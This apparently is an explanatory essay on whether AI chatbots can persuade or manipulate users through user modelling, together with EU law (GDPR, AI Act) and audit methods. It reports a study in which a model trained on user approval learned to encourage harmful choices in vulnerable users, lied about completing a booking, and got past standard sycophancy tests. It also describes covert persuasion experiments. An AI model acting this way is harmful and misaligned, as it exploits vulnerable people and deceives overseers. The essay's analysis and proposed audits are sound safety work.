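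A persuader also doesn't need personal details to beat an expert. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. The lead over debaters, including specially coached ones, disappeared when the systems had to write as briefly and slowly as people, which suggests that the number of claims matters most. The experiments didn't compare personalised with generic persuasion. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points with people who knew little about the issue and 5.4 points with people who knew more. A reading of expertise could therefore help someone choose whom to approach, though the difference is modest.

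These conversations lasted minutes, while the argument about con artists concerns weeks. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a longer period in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They told a chatbot to argue subtly against each user's existing view on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation. Four in ten users never received an argument. Users of the altered chatbot were also slightly more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it, which fits the idea that trust is easy to lose.

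That trial didn't test whether knowing users better would have helped, because the chatbot was instructed to raise one policy but wasn't instructed to study the person. Personalisation might also influence people through their relationship with the chatbot rather than through its arguments. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Repeated contact explained most of the changes in how they saw the chatbot, whether or not it remembered them. But people with a personalised chatbot differed in how they sought advice and shared information, and anything users share gives the model more information to infer from.

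### Finding the few who are easy to manipulate

All these trials report averages, which can hide serious harm to a small group. If personalisation made a chatbot 20 points more persuasive to 2% of people and no more persuasive to anyone else, the average gain would be 0.4 points, about the gain measured in Hackenburg and Tappin's trials. That result isn't evidence that such a group exists, but it doesn't rule one out.

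Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, show how a model could learn to find users who are vulnerable to manipulation. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to earn approval from simulated users, as a company might train on thumbs-up ratings. Some users talked to a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as drugs or violence. Most of them approved of sound advice, but a minority, whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the therapist, approved when it encouraged them to give in.

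Even when only 2% of users belonged to this minority, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It learned to pick out vulnerable people without being told to, because doing so earned the most approval from both groups.

The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language as it had before training, so these tests did not detect the change. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In one setting, where the chatbot couldn't complete a booking, this filtering stopped it from lying that it had, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

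The users were all simulated, and most of the descriptions made the vulnerable ones easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues report that the exact description made no difference and that the effect appeared even without a statement that the user was gullible. It is unknown how many real users would reward harmful advice, or how easily a model could identify them from their messages. Still, the experiment is the best support for the worry about user models. The model had to infer only one trait, and no one had to read that trait from its internal representations.

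A company could deliberately target dependent users by identifying them with a probe and sending only their conversations to a model that uses aggressive sales tactics. This would keep the practice away from users who might object, though the probe wouldn't make the model more persuasive.

### What European law covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, including opinions about them. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. A stored reading that a named user is a novice at statistics is much the same kind of assessment. The user can ask the company for a copy of the reading and for a correction if it is wrong.

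Stricter rules apply to data that reveal someone's health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. A company needs explicit consent or another specific exception to process such data. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the Court held that the rules extend to indirect evidence, such as the name of an official's partner, from which others could infer the official's sexual orientation. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court added that the rules apply whether or not the revealed information is correct, so a company can't defend a probe for religion by pointing out that it is often wrong. The stricter rules do not list expertise, gender, age or income.

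It is less clear how the GDPR treats an inference that nobody reads. Running a user's message through a model is already processing of personal data, but it is harder to say whether a vector that exists for a fraction of a second is itself information about the user. It very probably is if the company stores the vector with the user's account and has a decoder for it.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Whether or not anyone keeps a record, the ban applies if a system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It covers a system's effects as well as its objectives, so a company couldn't excuse a chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained by saying that nobody had planned its behaviour.

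But that list of vulnerabilities does not include gullibility, loneliness or ignorance. A chatbot might recognise a financial novice and steer them into a ruinous loan. This ban would apply if the chatbot exploited the person's poverty or old age, but probably not if it exploited only their ignorance of finance. A separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques might cover that case if the chatbot seriously impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision.

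### Reading the model on the user's behalf

A right to see one's data is of limited use if the company has never read the inferences that shape its chatbot's replies. A user who requested their file might receive old conversations and a few memory notes, but nothing showing that the chatbot had taken them for a beginner. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that displays such assumptions, and the method of Holmov and colleagues could reveal them to an auditor.

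Auditors can also learn a lot without reading activations. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's replies, so outsiders can look for it by repeatedly sending the same questions and watching for changes. This should work well against a chatbot that promotes one policy to everyone, but badly against one that misleads only 2% of its users, unless some of the auditors' invented users happen to resemble those users.

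Steering might reveal such behaviour even if an auditor hasn't invented a user who would trigger it. They could fit a direction in the model's activations that represents a user's dependence on the chatbot, push the activations along it during an ordinary conversation about drugs, and check whether the advice turns harmful more often than after random pushes of the same size. The therapy chatbot of Williams and colleagues would be a good first test, because its designers know what behaviour it learned and which users trigger it.

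An outside auditor would need the provider's help to do this with a closed model. Testing real users' conversations would also create the profiles that the audit is supposed to prevent. The auditor can avoid that problem by using invented users. With real users, the auditor could compute each reading on the provider's servers, compare it with the reply, and keep only the totals for each group.
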